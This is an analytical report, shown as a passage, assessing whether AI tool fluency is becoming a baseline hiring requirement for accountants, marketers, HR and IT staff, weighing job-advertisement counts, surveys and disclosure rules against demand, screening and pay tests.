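# Is AI Tool Fluency Becoming a Baseline Hiring Requirement Outside Engineering?

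## The claim and how it could be tested

AI tool fluency is the ability to get reliable, useful work out of AI tools in one's own job, including checking and correcting what they produce. Some employers already refuse to hire software engineers who lack it. Others have begun to ask for it when they recruit accountants, marketers, human resources specialists and systems administrators. Some also want staff in these jobs to build small programs with AI. The strongest version of the claim is that accountants who cannot use AI tools well will soon not get hired at all, even if they are good at accounting.

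Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI and chairs the course company Coursera, came close to this position at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In the panel transcript, Digital Watch's *Corporate Ladders, AI Reshuffled* (2026), he vows never again to hire an engineer who does not know how to code with AI, and calls coding an early sign of what is coming in other sectors. He said his best recruiters write code to screen CVs, a marketer builds campaign websites without waiting for an engineer, and his chief financial officer's team automates its own document processing. He saw a growing productivity gap between non-engineers who build software with AI and those who do not. He expected the gap to spread beyond Silicon Valley, and invited the audience to yell at him in two years if it had not.

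That claim is about output, and Ng did not extend his refusal to marketers or accountants. Stellar Moments' *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an interview with India's Economic Times in which he "strongly prefers" marketers and HR staff who can write software with AI. So in early 2026 one of the idea's best-known advocates, who also sells courses, was still describing a preference rather than a requirement outside engineering.

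Derby Chukwudi, a Davos audience member, asked why everyone should code, given comparative advantage, the economic principle that people produce more in total when each concentrates on what they do relatively best. Ng granted that his marketer codes nowhere near as well as a good developer with ten or twenty years' experience. Christopher Pissarides, an economist at the London School of Economics, compared programming to the French that English schoolchildren learn without ever becoming translators. He also said the argument does not apply to about half the workforce, in care, hospitality and retail, because their work does not call for AI. Under either reply, accountants need not become engineers, but how much skill a non-specialist needs remains an open question.

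Employers have been vague about what AI fluency means. WWT's *Should You Still Learn to Code in an A.I. World?* cites a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of more than 9,000 executives, 66% of whom said they would not hire someone without AI skills, and adds that nobody could tell what those skills were. Hannah Calhoon, a vice president at the job site Indeed, told The Nightly's *AI skills now creeping into nontech jobs* that no universal standard for AI fluency exists. Some employers want only curiosity and a willingness to learn, while others want success stories and a plan for applying AI to the job.

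### Literacy, fluency and light programming

Two kinds of tool matter here. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions and drafts text in conversation. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, takes one instruction and carries out many steps on its own, such as opening files, writing and running code, and producing documents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by this ability to act on the user's behalf.

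AI literacy is basic knowledge of what AI tools do and where they fail. An accountant with AI literacy can ask a chat assistant to draft a reminder to a client about an overdue invoice, and knows that the draft may contain a wrong date or an invented payment term. In a framework issued in February 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor describes literacy as the baseline for using AI tools in any job, meaning the minimum that every worker ought to know. The framework is voluntary guidance for training programmes and does not establish that employers reject applicants who lack this knowledge. The department also notes that "fluency" sometimes means a higher level of mastery and sometimes the same thing as literacy, so a survey about one may describe the other.

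Fluency, as used here, is the higher bar. If the same accountant writes a monthly commentary on the company's costs, being fluent means building a reusable prompt that includes last month's approved text, the house format and the size of change that needs explaining, then following a fixed routine to trace every figure in the draft back to the accounts. Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks, applies a similar standard to all its new hires. The minimum in its *One year later* is "repeatable systems, not one-off prompts", and candidates must also show that they evaluate outputs and take responsibility for the results. Zapier's table for marketers, as reproduced in *How AI-Enabled Are You?*, rates someone who uses AI only for first drafts as unacceptable.

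The definition should include checking because the tools still make mistakes that look like finished work. Ng's letter *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills* is enthusiastic about marketers and recruiters taking on wider roles, but it warns that even the best models' data analyses are frequently wrong. *AI Fluency*, a glossary from Claude's maker, Anthropic, likewise divides fluency into delegation (deciding what to hand to the tool), description (explaining what one wants), discernment (judging what comes back) and diligence (using it responsibly).

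Light programming is when people who aren't software engineers make scripts, small internal tools or automated workflows, usually by describing them to an AI tool. Suppose an accountant wants to match the company's record of payments against the bank's, entry by entry. She tells a coding agent that amounts must agree exactly, dates may differ by up to three days, and one payment may settle several invoices. The agent writes and runs the script. She tests it on a month she has already matched by hand and looks into every mismatch.

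Very little of this is coding knowledge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant new to Python who specifies the reconciliation rules and catches the case that the script mishandles at month-end. Under the study's ratings, that accountant would count as an expert at the task. The work depends mainly on knowledge of the job itself, which makes it harder to treat light programming as a separate skill that employers could screen for. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers other than developers already made up about a fifth of Codex users by June, and that some were building lightweight tools that once needed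 an engineer.

### What would make it a baseline

A skill is a baseline hiring requirement if lacking it rules an applicant out and having it brings no further advantage. Few accountants would get a job without being able to use a spreadsheet, for example, but they don't get raises for it. Employers can also value a skill without requiring it. A preferred skill helps them choose between otherwise similar applicants, and a rewarded skill brings higher pay.

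Three tests follow from that definition. Under the demand test, employers should ask for the skill in most advertisements or interviews for an occupation. Under the screening test, applicants who lack it should get noticeably fewer interviews than otherwise equally qualified applicants who have it. Under the pay test, workers who have it should no longer earn more than comparable workers who do not.

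The demand test is the easiest to run but also the easiest to misread. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found AI keywords in 4.2% of US advertisements at the end of 2025, but it counts any appearance of words such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", whether or not the advertisement states a requirement. The count can also miss requirements, because employers seldom list what they take for granted. They may instead check for it later, as Zapier does in its application form, first screening, skills test and executive interview. A low count is therefore evidence against the claim but does not refute it.

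The screening and pay tests can give opposite answers, since one concerns who gets through the door and the other concerns scarcity.

| | Workers with the skill earn more | Workers with the skill earn no more |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants without it lose interviews** | Scarce requirement | Baseline criterion |
| **Applicants without it do as well** | Rewarded skill | Skill with little weight in hiring |

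Flat pay, shown in the right-hand column, proves nothing by itself, because it would occur both if everybody had the skill and if no employer cared about it. Some of the current reporting falls in the top left-hand cell. Hale (2026), in *That is the wrong model for the AI era*, reported that employers now expect basic AI skills from all workers and that most would pay a premium. Fortune (2025) put the extra pay for AI skills at 28%, and one of its interviewees, discussing customer service workers, attributed the extra pay to the difficulty of finding people who combine human judgement with fluency.

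Employers can expect a skill of everyone and still pay extra for it if fluent applicants remain scarce, or if they expect literacy and pay extra for fluency. Zapier's experience suggests the premium could also last because employers raise their standards. After a year, Zapier raised its minimum, so it was no longer enough to use AI with purpose and be able to describe the impact. If employers keep raising the minimum, the fluency they once paid extra for can become a baseline while they pay extra for greater fluency.

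Falling recruitment makes the screening test harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Fewer vacancies lower every applicant's chances, so an accountant who can't find work may not have been rejected for lacking AI skills. A fair test would compare fluent and unfluent applicants for the same vacancies.

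### Access, fluency and exposure

Much of the argument for a baseline rests on productivity, and the figures in circulation measure at least three different things. Take a report that needs 60 minutes without AI. If the average worker with a tool finishes it in 45, the gain from access is 15 minutes. If skilled users finish in 30 and clumsy ones in 55, the gap due to fluency is 25 minutes, and it exists only among people who all have the tool. AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, describes the job and says nothing about how well anyone in it uses the tools. (The minutes are invented for illustration.)

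Ng conflated exposure and fluency at Davos. He said that AI could do perhaps 30–40% of many jobs, which is a claim about exposure, and that someone who knows how to use AI will replace someone who does not, which is a claim about fluency. The second claim does not follow from the first. Even in a highly exposed occupation, there would be almost no fluency gap if the tool were so easy that a beginner got nearly the full benefit. An employer could then hire the best accountant available and buy a licence. Screening for fluency makes sense only if the gap between skilled and unskilled users is large and a new recruit cannot close it quickly on the job.

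Some of the gain from AI can't be credited to individual workers. The people Anthropic interviewed often said that the most valuable uses of AI came from reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Ng made a similar point about loans. Automating the preliminary approval saves a little money, but redesigning the process around that step lets a lender answer in ten minutes instead of a week. Hiring fluent loan officers one at a time would not make the process that fast, so a company that credits the whole improvement to its staff's skills will overestimate what fluency is worth in an applicant.

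### Comparing like with like

Anthropic's Claude Code study shows how hard it is to isolate fluency even when everyone has the same tool. A model rated each user's expertise at the task from the transcript, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify and who corrected whom. A session counted as a "verified success" if the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novices' sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above.

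The move from 15% to 28% is a rise of 13 percentage points, or 87%, because 13 is 87% of 15. Both figures are correct, and the larger one makes better headlines. But a difference in percentage points is hard to interpret without the starting percentage. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when the conversation produced something like a document or code. That is a small change if half of all users normally check facts and a drastic one if 5% do.

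Expertise may not have caused the better results. The experts may have chosen easier tasks, or they may be more capable people who would have done well with any tool. This would be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who ended up in each group and not from the thing being studied. Anthropic's researchers recognized this problem and compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad occupational group. They rightly call this a partial answer, since people can't be matched on qualities that weren't recorded. The same caution applies to the Fluency Index, which describes its findings as correlational. Users who refined their requests over several rounds also questioned Claude's reasoning more often, but a demanding task could lead to both behaviors.

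Random assignment also balances the unrecorded qualities. If a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 bookkeepers and gives an AI tool only to those who get heads, ability, ambition and age will be spread about equally across the two groups. Any later difference in output beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the tool. A company can randomise access by handing out licences by lottery, and a researcher can test screening by adding a line about AI skills to half of a batch of otherwise identical CVs and counting the replies. Fluency is harder to study this way because researchers cannot assign it. The nearest substitute is to randomise an offer of training, which measures the effect of the course, not of years of practice. Pay is harder still, because employers set it, and the people who earn more for AI skills may have been heading for better-paid jobs anyway.

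## How often job advertisements mention AI

Software can search millions of online job advertisements for AI mentions, meaning any AI-related keyword. These mentions have become much more common since 2023, but in the United States and Britain they still appear in fewer than half of the advertisements for any occupational group, including data analysts. Many of these mentions have nothing to do with the applicant's skills.

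### How researchers count

Indeed Hiring Lab calculates the share of job advertisements that contain at least one AI-related keyword, as a seven-day average. The keywords include both terms that predate ChatGPT, such as "machine learning" and "data science", and newer ones, such as "large language models". The lab's analysis of advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025 used 591 keywords, including "vibe coding", which means making software by telling an AI tool what one wants.

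This method is quick and treats every advertisement alike, but it does not distinguish AI that is part of the job from AI mentioned in describing the company. An advertisement for a payroll clerk at a company that calls itself "AI-first" counts as much as one for an engineer who trains models. Because the list includes "data science", almost any advertisement for a data scientist will also count, whether or not the employer cares about AI tools. This helps explain why data and analytics has the highest share of any group.

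Lightcast collects online job advertisements, identifies the skills each one lists, and sells the data. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), an advertisement counts as an AI job if it lists at least one skill on Lightcast's AI list, which the company revises every year. The list ranges from technical skills to AI ethics and governance. The data exclude vacancies that employers don't advertise online.

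Counting skills reflects what employers want from applicants better than counting keywords, which can also appear in company slogans. But Lightcast's rule counts both required and optional skills. Lightcast also revises its skill list every year. As it adds skills, more advertisements qualify, so part of any rise may come from the longer list unless the company recounts earlier years too.

### How high the counts are

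The share of US job postings on Indeed that mention AI was 4.2% at the end of 2025 and kept rising through the first half of 2026. It reached 4.9% by the end of February and 5.4% by the end of April, according to the March and May issues of Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). In June it was 5.9%, which Indeed Hiring Lab compared with an earlier peak of 3.3% in 2022. The 2022 peak came mostly from machine learning and modelling work in data and computer science jobs, while the recent growth comes from generative AI.

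The share of job advertisements that mention AI varies widely by occupation. In December 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab found at least one AI keyword in 45% of US advertisements for data and analytics jobs and in 20% or more of those for software development and for IT systems. The share for marketing was 14.9%, up from 8.4% at the start of the year. In human resources it doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%, and in accounting it was 6%.

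British shares are higher. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Indeed’s 2026 Mid-Year UK Jobs & Hiring Trends Report* (2026) reports that 9.4% of UK job advertisements mentioned AI at the end of June 2026. The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*, which took its occupational figures from Indeed's charts, gives 30.7% for IT systems, 26.2% for marketing and 16.9% for banking and finance. The share was 48.8% in data and analytics and 46.7% in software development, but below 1% in cleaning, driving, home care and beauty. Indeed's similar count for India has reached 11.7%, according to Tech Observer's *AI job ads in India hit record share, Indeed data show*.

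The consultancy PwC, which analyses Lightcast's data, reports lower numbers. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds that 2.8% of US advertisements in 2025 required AI skills. That was more than a million advertisements, 66% more than in 2024. In the Canadian edition (2026), the share more than doubled in a year, from 1.6% to 3.5%. *AI now adding to headcount plans, but critical thinking skills lag* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the job site ZipRecruiter counted 7.4% of its jobs as AI-related in October 2026, up from 4% a year earlier.

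Some of the best-known figures show how fast mentions of AI are growing but not how common they are, which makes them easy to misjudge. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2026) cites a 70% yearly increase in US roles that require AI literacy, based on LinkedIn's data. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that AI-related advertisements at Employment Hero, which runs a hiring platform, grew by 607.9% in a year but still made up only 1.10% of its new listings. The same article reports that mentions of Claude in advertisements on SEEK, the Australian job site, rose 274% in a quarter, but it doesn't give the number of advertisements.

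### Why the counts disagree

Much of the difference between the American figures comes from their dates. PwC's 2.8% covers all of 2025, while Indeed's 4.2% is from the last days of that year, after the share had risen during the year. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*, a write-up of a 2025 conference talk by the company's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, reports a share still under 3% in data running to June. Indeed's average for the year would therefore be near PwC's figure. ZipRecruiter's 4% for October 2025 is also consistent with Indeed's series. ZipRecruiter's 7.4% a year later is roughly what Indeed's share would have reached if it had kept rising at its early 2026 pace of about half a percentage point every two months.

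Three counts that used different methods agree closely, which is good evidence that around 6 or 7% of job advertisements in the United States mentioned AI by the autumn of 2026. Their agreement does not show that they count the right thing, because all three could include the same empty mentions, and ZipRecruiter's phrase "AI-related roles" could cover both jobs that build AI and jobs that use it.

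Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Each job site has its own mix of employers and occupations, so a site with many advertisements for programmers will have a higher overall share than one full of restaurant jobs, even if employers in each occupation want the same things. Local rules also affect the wording. PwC's figure for Canada in 2025 was 3.5%, while Indeed's figure for Ontario that October was 9%, and employers there had begun to add references to AI because of a new law.

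The choice of search terms matters most when researchers ask which occupations mention AI. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence*, collected advertisements from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor in ten countries between December 2025 and May 2026. They used a language model to extract skills and assign each advertisement to an occupation. In every country, scientific, engineering and other technical occupations accounted for roughly 75–85% of AI-related advertisements. Management and business accounted for 10–20%, and health, education, services and the remaining groups for less than 5% each.

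That finding suggests that AI skills are still a specialist matter, but the study's design favours that result. Hilman and Koltai began their search with the terms artificial intelligence, data science, data analytics and business intelligence, then asked a language model to expand the list. Those terms will find many data scientists. The main skills in their results are Python, SQL (a language for querying databases), machine learning and data analysis, which describe technical work more than the use of an AI assistant. They also acknowledge that they did not check the model's classifications against advertisements labelled by people, and that online job sites may over-represent white-collar and urban vacancies.

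A different search can give the opposite result. The Jerusalem Post's *63% of roles requiring AI understanding are not in tech at all* reports an analysis of advertisements that require HR managers, physical therapists and even truck drivers to know AI tools. Both results could be correct, because a search for data science would miss ordinary office jobs that ask for an "understanding of AI". "Tech" may also mean an industry in one analysis and an occupation in the other. In that case, Hilman and Koltai would count a data scientist at a bank as technical, while the newspaper would count the same job as outside tech.

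In January 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab found that technology, mathematics and science jobs made up 6% of all advertisements in its Canadian data and 58% of those that mentioned generative AI. Advertisements for these jobs were therefore about 22 times as likely as others to mention generative AI. Yet 42% of the advertisements that mentioned it were for other jobs, because there are so many more of those jobs. The same data can support both a report that AI has spread into non-technical jobs and a report that non-technical employers rarely ask for it.

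PwC counts a job as an AI user job if the advertisement asks for AI literacy or applied AI skills, and as an AI developer job if it asks for advanced AI skills. User jobs accounted for about nine-tenths of the 2025 increase in US advertisements for AI jobs, some 427,000 compared with 44,000 for developer jobs. But a software engineer who works with a coding agent also counts as a user, so the split does not show how many of these jobs are outside engineering.

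Hilman and Koltai argue that AI skills are increasingly a precondition for getting an entry-level job, because entry-level advertisements share the largest number of AI skills with advertisements at other levels of seniority. This evidence does not establish a precondition. Their sample contains only advertisements found with AI-related search terms, so it cannot show what proportion of entry-level jobs ask for AI skills. Levels with more advertisements would also tend to share more skills with other levels, because more advertisements contain a greater variety of skills.

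### When the total shrinks

The share of job advertisements that mention AI can rise because more of them mention it or because the total falls. Both happened in British marketing. Indeed sets its indices of advertisements to 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic. The Decoder reports that by the summer of 2026, the index for marketing advertisements that mention AI had risen to 341, while the index for all marketing advertisements had fallen to 52.

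Marketing advertisements are about 6.6 times as likely to mention AI as they were in early 2020 (341 divided by 52). The number that mention AI grew 3.4-fold, while the total number fell by almost half, which by itself would have multiplied the share by 1.9. The share is now 26.2%, so it must have been about 4% in February 2020. The table shows these changes for every 100 marketing advertisements that employers placed in February 2020.

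| UK marketing advertisements | February 2020 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026, had the total stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| With an AI mention | 4.0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Without one | 96.0 | 38.4 | 86.4 |
| Share with an AI mention | 4.0% | 26.2% | 13.6% |

If the total number of job advertisements had not changed, today's share would be 13.6%, about half the published figure. The 6.6-fold increase in the share therefore does not mean that demand for AI skills rose 6.6-fold.

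The lower figure assumes that the slump removed only advertisements that did not mention AI. If employers had instead cut every kind of marketing job in equal proportion, the slump would not have changed the share mentioning AI, and the entire increase would reflect changes in what the remaining employers wrote. The shrinking total could therefore have contributed a factor of at most 1.9. The number of advertisements without an AI mention fell by 60%, from 96 to 38.4, but the indices don't show how much of that drop came from vacancies that disappeared and how much from changes in wording.

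In Britain, 26.2% of advertisements for marketing jobs now mention AI. That figure is the right starting point for the demand test, which concerns what employers ask of people they are now trying to hire. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging how fast the change is happening and whether it would survive a recovery in hiring. If marketing vacancies returned in their old form, the share would drop even if no employer had changed its mind about AI.

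The slump in total advertisements matters less in other occupations. On an index with a base of 100, British management advertisements that mention AI have risen to 344, while all management advertisements have fallen to 78. The share that mention AI has therefore risen 4.4-fold, and the fall in total advertisements can account for a factor of at most 1.3.

Indeed's index of all US job advertisements fell from roughly 160 in early 2022, around the time the share mentioning AI peaked at 3.3%, to 101 in June 2026, when the share was 5.9%. The share had grown by about 80%, but the number of advertisements mentioning AI had grown by only about 13%. The record shares of 2026 are therefore largely the result of a fall in total advertisements. The kind of work also changed over those four years, as AI mentions moved from data science towards generative AI.

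A fall in the total number of job advertisements accounts for most of Britain's lead over the United States in the share that mention AI. British advertisements are 32% below their level in February 2020, while American ones are back at about that level. For every 100 advertisements they placed in early 2020, British employers now place about 6.4 that mention AI, and American employers about 6.0.

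AI does not appear to have driven the slowdown in US job advertisements even modestly, according to *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that combined Lightcast's advertisements with a Census Bureau survey of businesses. It found no evidence that industries or firms that had adopted more AI were advertising fewer jobs. If AI had caused the fall in vacancies, the shrinking total would be part of AI's effect on hiring and not a distortion of the figures on AI skills. The note examined total advertisements and not particular occupations, so marketing could still be an exception.

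### What the mentions refer to

How informative a count of AI mentions is depends on their context. Indeed Hiring Lab examined that context in a sample of several hundred thousand US advertisements. It extracted the words around every AI keyword, used software to group the extracts by theme, and merged the resulting 27 themes into five categories. It then assigned each advertisement to the category that fitted it best.

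Just over half of the advertisements (52%) were mainly about building AI or using it directly. Another 13.6% referred to the employer's own recruiting software, for example to explain that a chatbot would handle the application. About 1% came from haulage companies that use AI to match drivers with loads, and about 8% concerned computer systems or AI products for customers. Roughly a quarter had no clear theme, including some from companies that invited applicants to join "the next great AI growth story".

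The reasons for mentioning AI varied greatly by occupation. In food preparation, 95% of the advertisements that mentioned AI did so in connection with recruiting tools, as did about 70% of those for nurses and medical technicians. If more advertisements in these occupations mentioned AI, it would mean that more restaurants and hospitals had bought hiring software. Among jobs outside technology, marketing, management and the arts had the highest share of mentions that concerned developing or directly using AI, at more than 60%. In human resources, over 40% of mentions concerned AI-powered platforms and services, which are mainly chatbots for customers.

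These proportions can be used to estimate how many of the advertisements that mention AI might require applicants to build or use it. At the end of 2025, 14.9% of US marketing advertisements mentioned AI. If the proportions still held then, at least 9% of all US marketing advertisements concerned building or using it. For human resources, the same assumption gives at most about 5%, out of the 8.8% that mentioned AI. For accounting, where 6% mentioned AI, applying the overall 52% gives about 3%, but this is little more than a guess because the mix of themes differs so much between occupations.

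The estimates can err in either direction. The category for building and using AI is too broad to measure AI tool fluency, because it puts engineers who develop models together with marketers who write prompts. Excluding the whole quarter without a clear theme, however, would discard some of the evidence for a baseline. Indeed's researchers give "familiarity with AI" as an example of a vague mention, and employers might well use such wording if AI literacy were becoming an ordinary expectation, as familiarity with email once did.

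Employers also seldom name specific tools. Nearly 74% of the advertisements in the sample used just the term "AI", and only 2% mentioned ChatGPT. An accountant reading such an advertisement can tell that AI matters to the company but not what to learn. SEEK's recent figures on Claude and Gemini suggest that named tools are becoming more common, at least in Australia, though most of the AI mentions there come from information and communication technology.

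### A disclosure law in Ontario

An Ontario law could change the number of job advertisements that mention AI without any change in demand for skills. Since 1 January 2026, employers there with 25 or more staff have had to state in any public job advertisement whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants (Wilson, 2026, *Ontario*). This requirement concerns the employer's software and has no bearing on what applicants must know.

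Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario job advertisements mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The share rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracks, and by at least 10 percentage points in 40 of them. Office jobs usually lead, but this time some of the largest increases were in pharmacy, retail, and personal care and home health. The share hardly changed among beauty, dental and veterinary businesses, many of which are too small for the law to cover.

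In the rest of Canada, the share tripled from 4% to 12%, partly because large retailers used the same disclosure in advertisements outside Ontario. Across nine other advanced economies, the average had risen only gradually, to 7% in May, and no country's share had risen by more than four percentage points since October. If Ontario's share had risen by no more than that without the law, it would have been 13% at most. Disclosures must therefore account for more than half of the mentions there, and probably closer to two-thirds. Indeed's researchers concluded that their Ontario figure now mainly measures employers' use of AI in recruitment.

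Canadian figures after October 2025 are not reliable evidence of demand for AI skills, and even the 9% for that month may include employers who prepared early for the disclosure law. Counts from places without such a law are also less reliable than they seemed, because Ontario's disclosures show how many employers were already using AI to sort applications without mentioning it. Where employers begin to mention it voluntarily, the count will rise in the same misleading way, but more slowly. An Ontario figure for accountants in 2026 would be close to meaningless, because it would look much the same whether one in ten accountancy firms wanted AI skills or none did.

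### A small group of employers

A baseline requirement also has to be widespread among employers. If a few large companies demanded AI skills in every advertisement and other employers didn't ask for them, an accountant without those skills could apply elsewhere. Indeed's chief economist reported in her 2025 talk that 1% of companies accounted for 90% of AI-related advertisements and that 95% of employers had none.

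The 95% figure is less striking than it sounds because many employers have only one or two vacancies at a time. When about 3% of all advertisements mention AI, about 97 in 100 employers with a single advertisement will not mention it, even if every employer is equally keen on AI. The 1% figure is better evidence of concentration, but large companies place a disproportionate share of all advertisements, and Gudell's summary did not include the share placed by the same 1% of companies.

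Even with that allowance, 90% is a very high figure for so few firms, and it is consistent with AI mentions coming mainly from technology companies and large corporations. This concentration also affects how to read the national averages, because a single company that adds a standard paragraph about AI to every advertisement can raise the count for several occupations at once. Ontario's retailers did this when they extended their disclosures to other provinces.

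The share of US advertisements that mention AI has about doubled since Gudell gave these figures. Some of the growth must have come from employers who had not mentioned AI before, unless the few who already did doubled their number of such advertisements. A new count of employers that mention AI would show whether more of them now do, and would be a better measure of a baseline requirement than another count of advertisements.

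### Does AI skill pass the demand test?

The demand test requires a majority of advertisements, and AI mentions fall far short of that in all four occupations. Analysis of the surrounding text shows that not every mention is a requirement. Even if every one were, the highest share would be 30.7% for British IT systems jobs, followed by 26.2% for British marketing. The shares for American HR and accounting were below 10% at the end of 2025.

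Indeed's tracker shows that AI mentions are growing in marketing, HR, finance and management while total vacancies in those fields are falling. In its British report, Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that employers are putting AI fluency alongside traditional expertise and in some cases above it. The tracker cannot support that ranking, because it does not account for what else employers ask for or how much weight they give each requirement.

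The counts could still understate demand if employers have stopped mentioning a skill they take for granted, but there is no sign of that yet. If it were happening, mentions should level off or decline in the fields where people have used AI tools longest. In data and software, close to half of job advertisements mention AI, and the share has kept rising. Those fields are an imperfect test, since a keyword such as "machine learning" may describe the job itself, but mentions haven't levelled off in marketing either, where the American share rose by three-quarters in 2025.

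The speed of the change is the best argument for taking the claim seriously. The share of American marketing advertisements that mention AI rose by 6.5 percentage points in 2025. If it kept rising by that many points a year, it would reach half around the middle of 2031, or in early 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion each year. Both dates assume that one year's growth continues, and a mention would still be weaker than a requirement. Even the earlier date falls after Ng's two-year horizon ends in January 2028, and marketing is well ahead of HR and accounting.

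## What the advertisements ask of accountants, marketers, HR and IT staff

In Singapore, about 60% of the job advertisements that mentioned AI in 2025 were for jobs outside technology, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). The figure comes from the country's Skills and Workforce Development Agency, which examined more than 300,000 advertisements a year. Employers want very different things from these applicants. One advertisement may be for a marketer who can write search advertisements with a chat assistant, and another for a finance chief who will decide how much to spend on AI.

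The evidence is best for marketing, where two groups have analysed the text of job descriptions. The evidence for accounting comes mainly from one software company's count, and the evidence for HR and IT staff is largely skill rankings and task analyses.

### Accountants

Datarails, which sells AI software to finance departments, found that 30% of US advertisements for accountants mentioned AI in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. WICPA's *Demand grows for AI skills in accounting roles* (2026), a notice from Wisconsin's professional body for accountants, reports that Datarails counted more than 5,000 advertisements for four finance jobs. Financial planning and analysis, which involves preparing budgets and explaining why results differ from them, had the highest share at 43%, up from 33%. The share was 31% for chief financial officers and 24% for controllers, who manage a company's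 accounts.

The figure for accountants is five times the 6% that Indeed found in accounting at the end of 2025. Part of the gap may come from the jobs covered, since Datarails chose four job titles and Indeed's accounting category presumably includes more junior work such as bookkeeping. Datarails also has an interest in a high number, because finance departments that think accountants need AI are more likely to buy from it. The 12-point rise is more credible than the level. If Datarails split its sample evenly across the four jobs and the two Januaries, it had around 600 accountant advertisements each time, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large between samples of that size. However, a different mix of employers in the second year could still have produced the rise.

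Even by Datarails' count, seven in ten advertisements for accountants do not mention AI. It is unclear how many of the rest require AI skills, because WICPA's notice describes them first as advertisements that "require" AI capabilities and then as ones that "mentioned" AI. WICPA reported the figures to its members as news and did not specify what accountants should be able to do with AI.

In *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce*, Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026) searched 157,552 English-language job advertisements from 2018 to 2025 for selected terms. Mentions of "prompt engineering", or writing effective instructions for an AI model, rose sharply after 2021, while mentions of routine work such as "data entry" fell. That would fit a shift in bookkeeping from entering figures to checking them. But the study combines general job boards, one of them a sample from 2019, with several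 datasets that contain only AI or data jobs. If the AI datasets are more recent, both trends could come from the change of sources. The study's sector analyses also cover law, healthcare, software and design, but not accounting.

PwC sorts jobs by whether AI raises or lowers the human expertise they need. AI does the more basic tasks in "professionalised" jobs and the more expert tasks in "democratised" jobs, leaving people the rest. PwC puts finance managers in the democratised group. It cites the spreadsheet as a precedent. In the 1980s, spreadsheets took over much of the difficult work of bookkeepers and accounting clerks, whose numbers began a gradual decline. Financial analysts used the same software for more complex work, and their numbers multiplied.

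Spreadsheet skill is now a baseline for analysts, which suggests that AI fluency could become one in planning and analysis, where Datarails already finds the highest share. This precedent gives much less support for the same change in bookkeeping, where spreadsheets mostly reduced the number of jobs.

### Marketers

CXL (2026), a company that sells courses on AI for marketers, collected about 1,000 marketing job descriptions in January 2026 and 750 in May.

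| Share of marketing job descriptions that mention | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in any form | 30% | 37% |
| "AI tools" or "AI tooling" | 5% | 15% |
| "Automation" | 13% | 21% |
| Phrases such as "leverage AI" | 5% | 12% |
| ChatGPT or GPT | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Claude | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Perplexity (an AI search tool) | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Most of these increases are too large to be due to chance, if CXL collected both samples the same way. The overall level is about twice what Indeed found for US marketing at the end of 2025 and far above the figure for Australia, where 8.4% of marketing and communications advertisements on the job site SEEK mentioned AI in September 2026, according to Dynamic Business.

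CXL's own numbers contradict its conclusion that knowledge of specific tools is now "table stakes", the minimum for being considered at all. Claude appears in about 35 of the 750 descriptions from May, so a marketer who had never opened it could apply for about 95% of the jobs. CXL also describes a move from vague phrases such as "AI literacy" to practical requirements. But it reports both that such phrases dominated a year ago and that "AI literacy" hardly appeared in January, then became more common by May. The safer reading is that vague and specific wording both increased.

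In performance and growth marketing, which covers paid advertising that companies judge by measurable results such as clicks and sales, the share of job descriptions mentioning AI rose from 32% to 63%, compared with 28% in content and search marketing and 24% in both brand and social media work. CXL's explanation is that performance marketers already relied on automated rules and constant testing, so AI tools fit into their existing work. A share of 63% would pass the demand test if every mention were a requirement. But CXL does not give the number of performance jobs in its sample. If they made up a tenth of it, the 63% figure for May would rest on 75 descriptions, and the true share could be between about 52% and 74%.

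The share of job descriptions mentioning AI rose from 32% to 50% for directors and from 30% to 40% for mid-senior staff, but hardly changed for entry-level jobs. CXL takes this to mean that employers already assume beginners have AI skills, though the entry-level share would also stay flat if employers did not care whether beginners had them.

*AI in U.S. Marketing Job Postings* (2026), a study from Poznań University of Economics and Business, covers 319 US advertisements found by searching Indeed for "AI & marketing", all with "marketing" in the job title. It sorts the duties they list by AI competency. About half of the advertisements (49.8%) included AI-based communication, meaning personalised or targeted messages. Sales intelligence, such as finding likely customers, appeared in 40.1%, and insights about customers in 29.2%. Only 10% mentioned generating content with AI.

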